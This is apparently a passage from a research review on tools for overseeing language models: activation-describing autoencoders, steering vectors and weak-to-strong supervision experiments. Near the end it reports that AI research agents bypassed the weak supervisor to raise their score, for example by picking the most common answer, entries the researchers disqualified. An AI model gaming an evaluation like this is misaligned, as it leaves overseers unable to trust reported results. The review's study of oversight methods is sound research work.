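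Performance on this test improved early in training and then plateaued. Feeding the autoencoder more layers and positions didn't help. The researchers suspect that activations contain little information about what the model would have done if the prompt had been different. They point to a separate experiment in which several methods of reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting the effect of changes to a prompt. An overseer may therefore learn from a description that the model detected a cue, but not whether the cue determined the answer.

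The descriptions also contain false statements. To reduce them, Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, as judged by a language model. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had artificially added to the activations. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward covers only claims that can be checked against the text. A false claim about what the model was "thinking" may read as smoothly as a true one, and a layperson has no obvious way to notice it.

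Someone with expertise in the tool still has to decide which activations it should describe. Some of the test models were trained to keep a word secret. For six of the words, the standard autoencoder revealed the secret more reliably from an early layer than from the layer it was trained on. Averaging activations over a long passage takes less compute, but it hid the secret word, which showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply. Averaging made it easier to detect invented facts, because signs of these appeared throughout the passage. The best setting therefore depends on what the overseer is looking for. A version that reads many layers at once removes the need to choose a layer.

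A related tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards groups of activations with poor readings and filters out spurious words. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the result as preliminary. This filtering shifts some of the expertise needed from the person reading the output to the person building the tool.

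Anthropic already relies on such methods to some extent. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team now focuses more on work that can improve safety within about 18 months and less on a complete account of how models work. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. Bazzani and Mossing note that auditors commonly use natural language autoencoders to examine models before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used independent methods in their audit to corroborate what the autoencoders' descriptions suggested. Non-experts need such a check at least as much as the specialists who build these tools, and the easiest one is often to change the suspected cue and run the model again.

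## Steering language models from short descriptions

To use a steering vector, an overseer describes a concept, such as "formal tone", in a sentence, and a program finds a matching direction in the model's activations. An overseer who deletes features starts with the features instead and has to work out what each one means.

### From a sentence to a vector

A second language model usually turns the one-sentence description into examples. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write 72 replies to ordinary requests, each incorporating the concept. For contrast, they collected 72 replies that the model to be steered gave without special instructions. The full set of examples for one concept cost less than a cent.

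A program computes the steering vector from the model's activations on the two sets, at one layer:

vector = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

While the model writes a reply, the program adds a multiple of this vector:

new activation = old activation + strength × vector

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose a model's activations contain only two. The model reads three formal texts and three ordinary ones.

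| Text | Formal | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (5, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (4, 3) | (0, 1) |
| Average | (4, 2) | (1, 1) |

The vector is (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1). If the model's activation is (1, 2) while it writes a reply, steering with a strength of 1 changes the activation to (4, 3), which matches one of the formal texts. A strength of −1 gives (−2, 1) and should make the reply less formal. A strength of 5 gives (16, 7), which is far from every activation in the table, so the model may well produce nonsense.

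Suppose the first number tracks formality and the second tracks length. The formal texts were longer on average, so the vector makes replies longer as well as more formal. If someone shortened the formal texts to match the ordinary ones, their average would become (4, 1) and the vector (3, 0), which affects only formality. The overseer, who asked only for a formal tone, would have to read the contrast texts or the steered replies to discover the problem.

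### The decisions a sentence leaves open

Someone has to choose the layer, the strength, the contrast texts, and sometimes the token at which to read the activations. Wu and colleagues fixed two layers for each model and used GPT-4o mini to supply the texts. A program then tried 14 strengths for each concept, and a language model judged which worked best. None of these choices required domain expertise, but people with tool expertise had to set up the procedure.

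Strength is the hardest of these settings to avoid. Raising the strength made replies less relevant to the user's request for every steering method that Wu and colleagues tested. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes finding the right value as "non-trivial". The researchers tried eight strengths between 1 and 100 and chose 10.

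### Prompting as the rival

An overseer who can describe a concept in a sentence can also ask the model for it. Wu and colleagues compared steering with prompting on two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts taken from short descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. To prompt for a concept, they had a language model write an instruction based on it, then placed the instruction before the user's request.

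The judge rated each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the request, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. Any rating of 0 makes the whole score 0, even for a fluent reply that focuses on the concept but doesn't address the question.

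| Method | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method | 0.741 |
| Best steering vector, found by further training | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Prompting beat every steering method at both layers of both models. It also improved a great deal on the larger model, while the steering vectors did not. This helps overseers without tool expertise, because they can write a prompt without choosing a layer or steering strength, and prompts work on models whose activations they can't access.

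A vector that detects a concept well can still be poor at steering a model towards it. Wu and colleagues used the difference of averages to detect which texts contained a concept, and it scored 0.942 out of 1, the highest of all the methods. Yet choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept, instead of by their descriptions, made steering slightly worse. An overseer therefore can't test a steering vector by checking that it responds to the right texts.

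The choice of concepts may have put steering at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues attribute some of the autoencoders' poor performance to the automatic feature descriptions, which often refer to particular words and miss broader ideas. But the scoring may have missed some of the harm that steering does. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench checks for side effects only through fluency and instruction following, so a vector that made every reply longer might lose no points.

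### Better vectors from the same descriptions

Later work has improved steering without requiring more from the person who describes the concept. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested 512 concepts, including fears, moods and kinds of expert. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, general statements to comment on. Half of the statements came with an instruction to play a role, such as someone who is afraid of marriage.

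The results depended heavily on which token the researchers read the activations from, a detail few overseers would think about. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which introduce the model's reply. When the researchers read the activations at the first of these tokens, they could steer the model towards 75% of the fears and 73% of the moods. When they used the token that closes the role label, they could steer it towards 10% of the fears and 99% of the moods. An overseer who used only that token might have concluded that the model couldn't imitate most fears, and rewording the descriptions probably wouldn't have helped.

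Davarmanesh and colleagues made these choices using the model's attention, which measures how much each token draws on earlier ones. Their program reads the activations at the token that draws most on the role instruction, gives more weight to examples where that token draws on it strongly, and identifies the layers worth steering. This raised the share of concepts they could steer from under 50% to about 95%.

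Better methods have narrowed the gap with prompting and reversed it on some tests. The method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) beat the difference of averages by 0.36 to 0.47 points on AxBench. Prompting still did best there, but the new method outperformed it on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion with all three models. Tuning the settings separately for each AxBench concept added 0.14 to 0.19 points, so the technical decisions still matter.

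In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built controls into a three-billion-parameter model from the start. During training, the model receives signals about the upcoming text through a separate channel. The signals come from 844 control units, each of which groups related autoencoder features and has a written description. To steer the model, a user types one sentence, which a program converts into settings for the units.

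Matching the user's sentence to the units' descriptions produced settings with a similarity of only 0.03 to those computed from examples of the concept, where 1 would mean the same direction. A correction learned from other concepts raised the similarity to 0.41. A unit's description was a poor guide to its effect, as with the autoencoder features that people delete by hand.

With the correction, the user needs no more expertise than writing a prompt takes. On 100 AxBench concepts, the model expressed the requested concept about as strongly as two ordinary models of similar size did when prompted. Its replies were worse overall, although the ordinary models were trained on at least twenty times as much text. This approach shifts nearly all the tool expertise to the developers, but it can't help an overseer whose model already exists.

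### Broad requests and exact ones

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering becomes harder as requests become more specific. Its benchmark, SteerEval, has 72 concepts from three domains: personality, sentiment and language features. Each domain has three levels of detail.

| Level | Personality | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| What to express | Autonomy | High enthusiasm |
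| How to express it | Through self-directed choice | With celebratory emphasis |
| Exact wording | Include "self-authored" | Include "hooray" |

A language model again scored the replies on concept, relevance and fluency, this time from 0 to 4. The next table shows the combined scores for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three domains.

| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
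|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Vector found by further training | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Control weakened as requests became more specific, but only for steering vectors. The simplest vector worked as well as a prompt for the broadest requests but had almost no effect when the request was for exact wording. The trained vector weakened less but still became much less effective than prompting. Xu and colleagues found much the same pattern with two other models, except that prompts with three examples outperformed the vectors even for broad requests.

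Making the vector stronger did not solve the problem. As its strength increased, replies usually expressed the concept more clearly until they began to lose fluency and relevance. With exact wording, the concept score often stayed low even after the replies deteriorated. This may explain some of the poor results on AxBench, where many concepts were quite specific.

Steering vectors work best for broad concepts, whereas in a concept bottleneck model broad concepts limit what a correction can achieve. Steering therefore suits an overseer with only a rough idea of what they want. Someone who knows the exact word they want can put it in a prompt and quickly check the reply.

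### Concepts that are cheap to steer

Broad concepts also vary in how much work it takes to find a good vector. Robertson and colleagues measured this for 20 concepts, including "apathetic" and "culinary-centric", the habit of discussing everything in terms of cooking. A program tried different layers and strengths, and a language model judged the replies each time. The researchers counted how many trials the program needed to come within 5% of its best result.

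Searching every layer took the program 13.7 trials on average. It needed 8.2 when it searched only the 15 layers where the contrast examples gave the most consistent direction for the concept. The final results were about as good, but the shortcut noticeably hurt performance for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points out of 100 in the worst case. The program can calculate this consistency before any steering, so the overseer doesn't need to know in advance which layer to steer for a concept such as apathy.

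Some concepts remained expensive because their direction changed with the subject of the conversation. Robertson and colleagues measure this by comparing the vectors they get from different examples. Two vectors have a similarity of 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The measure is

granularity = average similarity within the same question / average similarity over all examples

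For example, suppose the concept is "economic" and there are two questions, with five pairs of contrasting prompts for each. Every pair gives the direction (1, 0) for a question about rent and (0, 1) for a question about a love poem. Of the 45 possible comparisons between the ten vectors, 20 are within a question and have a similarity of 1, while the other 25 are between questions and have a similarity of 0. The average similarity is 20/45, or about 0.44, so the granularity, its reciprocal, is 2.25. The average vector, (0.5, 0.5), fits neither question well. If all ten vectors had pointed the same way, the granularity would have been 1.

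Despite its name, granularity measures how much a concept's direction depends on context, not how narrow the concept is. Higher granularity went with worse final results (a correlation of −0.46) and longer searches (0.44), but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in each.

The measure also suggests when rewriting the examples could help. If different prompts give different directions for the same question, someone can improve the prompts or remove the outliers. If they give similar directions for each question, but the direction changes between questions, better wording probably won't help much, because the model seems to represent the concept differently in different contexts.

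### Writers with sliders

All these results come from programs that scored replies. Few studies have given the controls to ordinary users. According to *Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs*, steering is mostly limited to technical researchers, and existing interfaces overwhelm laypeople with too many options. In the paper's user tests, the most valuable use for laypeople was creating personas for particular purposes.

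*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) removes even the need to write a description. A language model writes 30 versions of a text, and the system finds up to three directions along which the activations vary most. Another language model compares the versions at each end of a direction and names the direction, for example "Formality". The user changes the draft by moving sliders, one for each direction.

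Sixteen people revised texts with both the sliders and ordinary prompts, and half of them used the sliders first. The shared tasks were descriptions of a night market and a thunderstorm, a message celebrating a project launch, and an urgent request for help with a software crash. Each participant also chose a task of their own. All of them had experience writing prompts, and 13 used AI for writing or editing every day, but they didn't need to know anything about activations.

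| | Prompts | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Effort (median, out of 7) | 6 | 2 |
| Time per task (average) | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Perceived success (median, out of 7) | 6 | 6 |

The sliders made the work easier and faster, but participants didn't feel more successful with them or clearly prefer them. Nine felt more in control with sliders and seven with prompts, and participants split evenly on which they would use for their own writing. Several wanted both, which the full system allows but the experiment discouraged. Nobody independently judged the finished texts, so it isn't known which method produced better writing.

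Participants said that the sliders helped them find properties they hadn't thought to name. All 16 agreed that they wanted to adjust these properties, and 15 said they wouldn't have thought to request the same changes in a prompt. One wanted a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable, and chose a slider called "Dissonance", saying, "I couldn't think of how to describe it". In other cases the slider only supplied a better word. For example, a participant who wanted "more seriousness" recognised "Formality" as what they had meant.

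These ratings may overstate how much people discovered. Participants gave them after using the sliders, when it is hard to judge what they would have thought of on their own. One slider for the software crash was called "Urgency", although the task had asked for an urgent message. Before seeing the sliders, participants also wrote notes about what they intended to change. These notes are better evidence, but Mallavarapu and Gu report them only as individual examples.

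A list of suggestions from a chatbot might have helped in the same way. In a small follow-up, eight other people compared the slider names with names proposed by a commercial language model. They rated 29% of the slider names as useful and unexpected, compared with 17% of the chatbot's. They saw only the names, so the test did not measure whether the sliders would also have led to better revisions.

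Participants generally found the slider labels accurate, but were lukewarm about whether a slider changed only what its label described. Thirteen of the 16 used a view that highlighted changes to the text, and nine kept it open throughout the slider tasks. Highlighting makes side effects easy to catch in a few paragraphs of prose. Five people also typed in a property of their own, which the system turned into a new slider in about 19 seconds. The system wrote the contrasting examples and computed the vector without showing them either step.

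### Gifts, holidays and restaurants

*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) studied preferences about everyday plans. The study recruited 14 people in the United States and Canada, of whom seven used language models daily, five weekly and two less often. Each person planned a gift, a holiday, a restaurant visit and some meals, using a different version of a chatbot for each task.

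One version used only prompts. Another added a slider, for example from "budget" to "luxury". In the third, people repeatedly chose between two replies before the conversation so that the system could estimate the right steering strength. The fourth adjusted the strength based on what people said during the conversation. The researchers had chosen the properties in advance, and GPT-4o had written the examples used to make the vectors.

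Participants rated their preferences before they started, and Bo and colleagues measured how closely the chatbot's suggestions matched those ratings. The correlation was 0.46 with the slider, 0.59 with the paired choices, 0.26 with automatic adjustment and 0.11 with prompts alone. Only the correlations for the slider and the paired choices were statistically significant.

The highest figure is weak evidence about steering. With paired choices, the steering strength the system chose barely correlated with what the chatbot then suggested (0.04). One participant ended up with a strong setting for budget gifts, disliked the results and repeatedly asked for more luxurious gifts. People seem to have used prompts to overcome poor settings, so the slider results are better evidence that steering itself helped.

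Even that comparison favours the slider, because its label reminded people of the property the researchers were measuring. Someone with only a text box might never mention price and still be happy with the suggestions. Participants did not report significantly more satisfaction or control with any steering version than with prompts alone, though they did expect the steered chatbots to remember their preferences better. Since the researchers named the properties, the study can't show whether sliders help people discover new ones.

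### Taste and fact

In both studies, the participants were the authority on what they wanted. If a writer prefers a warmer message, nobody can show that the preference is mistaken, though the recipient may not respond as the writer hopes. But the answer to a medical question doesn't depend on what the user wants. Steering a model towards "emergency" may lead it to call more cases emergencies without changing which cases are urgent, so the user needs some other way to identify the urgent ones.

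Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether steering could correct medical errors. They used 400 short cases, half written by a physician and half taken from real patients' messages. Three physicians judged that 144 of the cases described a hazard that needed action. Two small language models, Steerling-8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, missed more than half of these hazards. Steerling-8B is a concept bottleneck model with 33,732 medical concepts, and Qwen 2.5 7B is an ordinary model from Alibaba.

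| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: switch off 20 hazard-related concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: switch off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: raise 20 hazard-related autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

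Changing Steerling's hazard-related concepts worked no better than changing random ones, and both did more harm than good. Switching the hazard concepts off corrected more errors than switching them on, which an overseer relying on the concepts' names would hardly have guessed. Only the strong steering vector produced a clear gain, and it left three quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected. The gain is probably overstated, because Basu and colleagues computed the vector from the same cases they tested it on. The table also leaves out false alarms, which constantly steering the model towards "hazard" could easily increase.

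More medical knowledge might not have helped, because the interventions already used physicians' judgements of every case, far more than a one-line description provides. Qwen's activations also contained this information, since a simple classifier could use them to rank a hazardous case above a harmless one 98% of the time. As on AxBench, the concept was hard to control through the activations even though it was easy to detect in them.

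In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) had more success with expert labels. They used hospital discharge summaries that trained coders had labelled with diagnosis codes, and grouped the codes into 17 broad categories, such as diseases of the circulation. They derived each category's vector from the difference between summaries inside and outside it. Steering several Qwen models with these vectors produced between 1.1 and 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases.

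The gain is small, and domain expertise is needed again because choosing which of the 17 vectors suits a patient is itself a judgement about the illness. Prompts may again be the simpler tool. When the researchers gave models a role that matched the case, accuracy rose by 2.9 to 11.2 points, though this range also includes models from another family.

Clinicians served only as judges in that study. They compared the model's answers without knowing how the researchers had prompted it, and tended to prefer answers for which the relevant concepts had been more active. When the difference in activity was largest, it predicted their preference 76% of the time. No published study seems to have asked doctors or other experts to steer a language model themselves on questions that they could answer but a layperson could not.

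## Weak-to-strong supervision experiments

In weak-to-strong supervision, a more capable model trains on labels from a less capable supervisor, usually a small language model that stands in for an inexpert person. The people who steered language models towards a tone or a holiday budget knew best what they wanted, but this supervisor knows less about the task than the model it trains. The experiments test whether flawed labels can still bring out what the model knows.

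Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this kind of experiment at OpenAI. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model (continue its training) on correct labels for a task, then have it label new examples. These weak labels include its mistakes.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

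The result is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, for a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means it reaches the ceiling, which is how well it would do with correct labels. A student with a high score can still make many mistakes, and the one in this example gets a quarter of its answers wrong.

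### Language tasks, chess and chat preferences

Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4, and the largest had about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 yes-or-no language tasks, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, and on chess puzzles that required finding the best first move. The third test was reward modelling, in which the model predicted which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

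| Task | Gap recovered by training on weak labels |
|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% with the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs of similar size |
| Chat preferences | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination, but the results were weakest for chat preferences, the task closest to what human overseers do today. With the same supervisor, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks and less of it on chess, so an overseer who is good enough for one model may not be for a larger one.

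The biggest improvement came from a confidence loss, which lets the student disagree with its supervisor:

loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the weak label + α × mismatch with the student's own yes-or-no answer

If the weak label is a firm "no" but the student leans towards "yes", setting α to 0.75, the value used for the largest students, makes training pull the student towards a 75% probability of "yes" instead of towards zero. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made small students slightly worse, perhaps because their own predictions deserved less weight.

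In chess, Burns and colleagues got better results when each model supervised a slightly larger one, in a chain ending with the largest, than when the smallest supervised the largest directly. The chain helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on chat preferences. For chat preferences, they instead first trained the student on the text of the conversations, without labels showing which replies people preferred, and recovered roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more of the gap.

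### When the student copies its supervisor

A student that reproduced its supervisor's labels perfectly would recover none of the gap, and ordinary training pushes the student toward copying those labels. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on chat preferences often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on chat preferences and 15 on language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct answers, which the overseer doesn't have.

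Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues suspect that language models struggle to fit each other's errors, at least with limited training data. To test what happens when copying is easy, they added the supervisor's verdict to the text of every question. The average fraction of the gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

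Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may predict a person's mistakes much more easily than a small model's. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may therefore overstate how well human supervision would work.

### Pointing to a concept the model already has

The hopeful explanation for these results is that a large model doesn't have to learn the task from weak labels. It may already represent striped chests, white throats and many other features of birds. If someone labels photographs for "striped chest" and gets 80% of them right, the labels still match that concept better than any other, so training can strengthen the right concept despite the errors.

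Burns and colleagues found some support for this by training a simple classifier to read the answers from the large model's activations. With correct labels, the classifier was right 72% of the time on average. Its accuracy rose to 78% when they fine-tuned the large model on weak labels before training the classifier on correct ones, so the flawed labels had made the right concept easier to find. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

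However, the supervisor may have contributed less than the gap recovered suggests, because the measure compares the student with its supervisor and not with the large model given a good prompt. On many language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct labels. Their original training data may also have included similar questions with answers.

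A test with images avoids that second problem. The students were vision models trained without labels, and the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The better student reached 64.2%, recovering about 41% of the gap between AlexNet and the 74.9% ceiling. Flawed labels can apparently bring out concepts that nobody had named for the model.

Cautious overseers might label only the examples they are sure about. Burns and colleagues simulated this by training on the supervisor's most confident labels. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not once they were 70% to 80% accurate. They also trained models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than without the training, and sometimes slightly worse. Correct labels on easy cases may not be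 enough to bring out a model's ability on hard ones.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the pointing idea. The strong model's prior knowledge narrows the concept to some combination of a small number, s, of independent directions, but doesn't determine which combination. Training on weak labels lets the model find the right one with a number of examples that grows as s^1.5, regardless of how many directions the full input has. If s is 100, that is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

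But their proof assumes that the supervisor's version of the concept is already close to the true one, and it does not guarantee that the student will get closer than the supervisor's error allows. The supervisor can therefore know much less than the student overall but must be nearly right about the concept in question, which fits a narrow specialist better than a layperson with a vague idea.

### Which mistakes disappear

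Whether the student copies a mistake depends on whether it can detect a pattern in when the mistake occurs. In a made-up example, a person labels 1,000 photographs of birds for "striped chest". Half of the birds have stripes, and the person gets 800 labels right. The student can detect stripes perfectly, and it learns the most common label for each kind of photograph it can distinguish.

| Where the person's 200 mistakes fall | What the student can detect | Student's accuracy |
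|---|---|---|
| At random, 100 on striped birds and 100 on plain ones | Stripes and shadow | 100% |
| On 200 striped birds in shadow | Stripes only | 100% |
| On 200 striped birds in shadow | Stripes and shadow | 80% |

If the person's mistakes are random, 400 of the 500 striped birds still have the right label, so the student learns the right rule. If the person always overlooks stripes in shadow, 300 have the right label. A student that can't detect shadow still learns the right rule, because most striped birds are labeled "striped", but one that can detect shadow learns to label striped birds in shadow as plain, repeating every mistake.

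The more perceptive student does worse here, but real models also favour some rules over others. A pretrained model may learn "striped" more readily than "striped unless in shadow", which could explain why the largest students that Burns and colleagues tested copied fewer mistakes.

Burns and colleagues tried a similar comparison with equally accurate sets of labels. On science questions, they used simple classifiers as both supervisor and student. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, so that the student could imitate it exactly, the student barely improved on it. When they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student did much better than its labels. With full language models, the student quickly learned to copy the errors when the labels were wrong for the longest questions.

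For a student that combines fixed features linearly and could represent the right answer exactly, the arithmetic is simple. Measured as average squares, the errors are

supervisor's error = part the student can fit + part the student can't fit

student's error = part the student can fit

The student's gain therefore equals how much it still disagrees with the weak labels after training. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) call this the misfit in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Measuring it doesn't require correct answers, so they propose using it to predict the gain and to choose between supervisors. If the student can't represent the right answer, though, some of the disagreement may come from its own errors.

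### An error of 0.4 that falls to 0.16

A supervisor can make a random and a systematic mistake at the same time. In an example from Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the right answer is a number y that varies around zero and has an average square of 1. The supervisor can detect y only when it is mixed with unrelated noise z, which varies by the same amount. Its best guess is cautious:

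guess = 0.6y + 0.49z

error = y − guess = 0.4y − 0.49z

The average square of this error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The student has a clean feature for y and nothing useful for predicting z, so it learns the rule 0.6y. Its error is 0.4y, with an average square of 0.16. The student's predictions don't contain the supervisor's noise, but they still underestimate every value by 40%.

The student in this example memorises the weak labels, including their noise, so it reproduces them almost perfectly on the training examples. The memorised noise has almost no effect on how it labels new examples. Closely matching the supervisor in training therefore doesn't always mean that the student has learned the supervisor's mistakes in a harmful way.

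Xue and colleagues' general formula compares the student with the same model trained on correct labels:

shortfall ≈ average square of S(I − W)y

Here y is the list of right answers, and W keeps the part of y that the supervisor's main features can express. The remainder, (I − W)y, is the supervisor's error. S keeps the part of that error that the student's main features can express. A supervisor with better features leaves less error for the student to copy.

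Xue and colleagues estimated the size of S(I − W) from the models' activations, without labels. The estimate correlated strongly with the student's error in experiments with 150 small models of molecules and 52 language models. Developers could use such an estimate to choose between small models as supervisors, but they can't calculate W for a person because the calculation requires a model's activations.

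In the example, the student's error is the square of the supervisor's, since 0.4² = 0.16. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives the same kind of relationship for a different simple network and gives conditions under which the student improves less or not at all. Where the relationship holds, halving the supervisor's error cuts the student's to a quarter, so a better supervisor is still well worth having even though the student corrects many of a poor one's mistakes.

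### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

A developer who can choose between several supervisors would naturally pick the most accurate. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show why this can be the wrong choice. In their main case,

student's error = its error with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error that it inherits

Suppose a student would have an average squared error of 2 even with correct labels. Its supervisor has an error of 5, made up of one part of size 4 and another of size 1, and the student inherits only one of them. The student's error is 3 if it inherits the smaller part, which is better than the supervisor's, and 6 if it inherits the larger part, which is worse. Li and Cai construct a pair of cases with these same totals, in which the supervisors' overall accuracy does not show which student will do better.

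A beginner who labels photographs of birds correctly 75% of the time and errs at random could produce a perfect student. A birdwatcher who is right 90% of the time, but always overlooks stripes in shadow, would produce a student that is also 90% right, if the student can detect shadow. Weighting the two people by accuracy would still favour the birdwatcher.

A developer can't generally tell from the supervisors' labels which kind of mistake they make. Li and Cai describe two situations in which the supervisors give exactly the same labels. In one, a student trained on a particular supervisor's labels turns out better than that supervisor, and in the other it turns out worse. A developer couldn't distinguish the two situations even with unlimited unlabelled examples.

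A sample of correct labels can. When the developer uses such a sample to decide how much weight to give each supervisor, the expected cost of choosing imperfectly shrinks roughly in proportion to

(number of supervisors − 1) / number of correct labels

This ratio doesn't include the number of features in the student. An expert with limited time might therefore help more by labelling a modest sample to find out which non-experts to rely on than by labelling as much of the training set as possible.

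Li and Cai's results cover students that learn linearly, and all their experiments use artificial data. They did not test this with people or with fully fine-tuned language models. In one constructed set of supervisors, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. It is not known how often real supervisors make structured errors like these.

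### Spurious correlations and changed data

Weak supervision can also fail because the supervisor and the student are trained on different mixtures of cases. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of cows, which usually appear in pastures, and camels, which usually appear in deserts. The supervisor is trained on photographs in which a small share of the animals have an unusual background. It then labels a second set of photographs for the student, in which the share of unusual backgrounds may differ.

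Their theory predicts that the student will outperform the supervisor if the two shares are equal and there are enough weak labels. If the shares differ, the student may fail to do so even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows. The squared difference is 81 times as large for shares of 5% and 50% (0.2025) as for shares of 5% and 10% (0.0025). Giving the student a more balanced collection of photographs can therefore reduce its gain if the supervisor never learned to handle the unusual ones.

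Experiments on several image datasets supported the theory. Liu and colleagues also found that training the student again on the examples where it is most confident, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, partly fixes the problem without anyone having to identify the unusual backgrounds. For human overseers, the theory suggests caution when someone who learned a task in one hospital labels data from another with a different mix of patients.

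*Trust Functions* (2026) studies the related problem of learning which of a supervisor's labels to trust. It notes that earlier work has not closed the gap between weak and correct supervision, and that confidently wrong labels can derail training when the data change. Filtering labels by a non-expert's confidence is therefore unsafe outside familiar cases.

Direct imitation can also damage abilities the strong student already has. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore trains the student on the difference between two supervisors, one better at the task than the other. Like a steering vector, this difference gives the student a direction in which to change, without requiring it to copy either supervisor's overall level of ability.

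### Better methods on small models

Much better training methods exist, at least for small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat preference task and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then researched the problem for a combined 800 hours and found a method that recovered 97%.

One of the agents' simpler methods fits the pointing explanation well. It keeps only the half of the weak labels that best match how the strong model itself organises the data, for example when inputs that the model represents similarly also share a label. Training on that half recovered 75% of the gap. But a supervisor's systematic mistakes can also form a consistent pattern, so such a filter might keep the most harmful ones.

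The agents' methods did not always work on other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, while the runner-up recovered 75% on mathematics and made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the method improved performance by half a percentage point, which could have been chance.

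The 97% result also required help that an outmatched overseer wouldn't have. The agents could submit any number of predictions and see how each set scored against the correct labels. Some found ways to bypass the supervisor. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the student to choose it. The researchers disqualified such entries, which they could recognise because they understood the task and had the answers.

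### People as the weak supervisors

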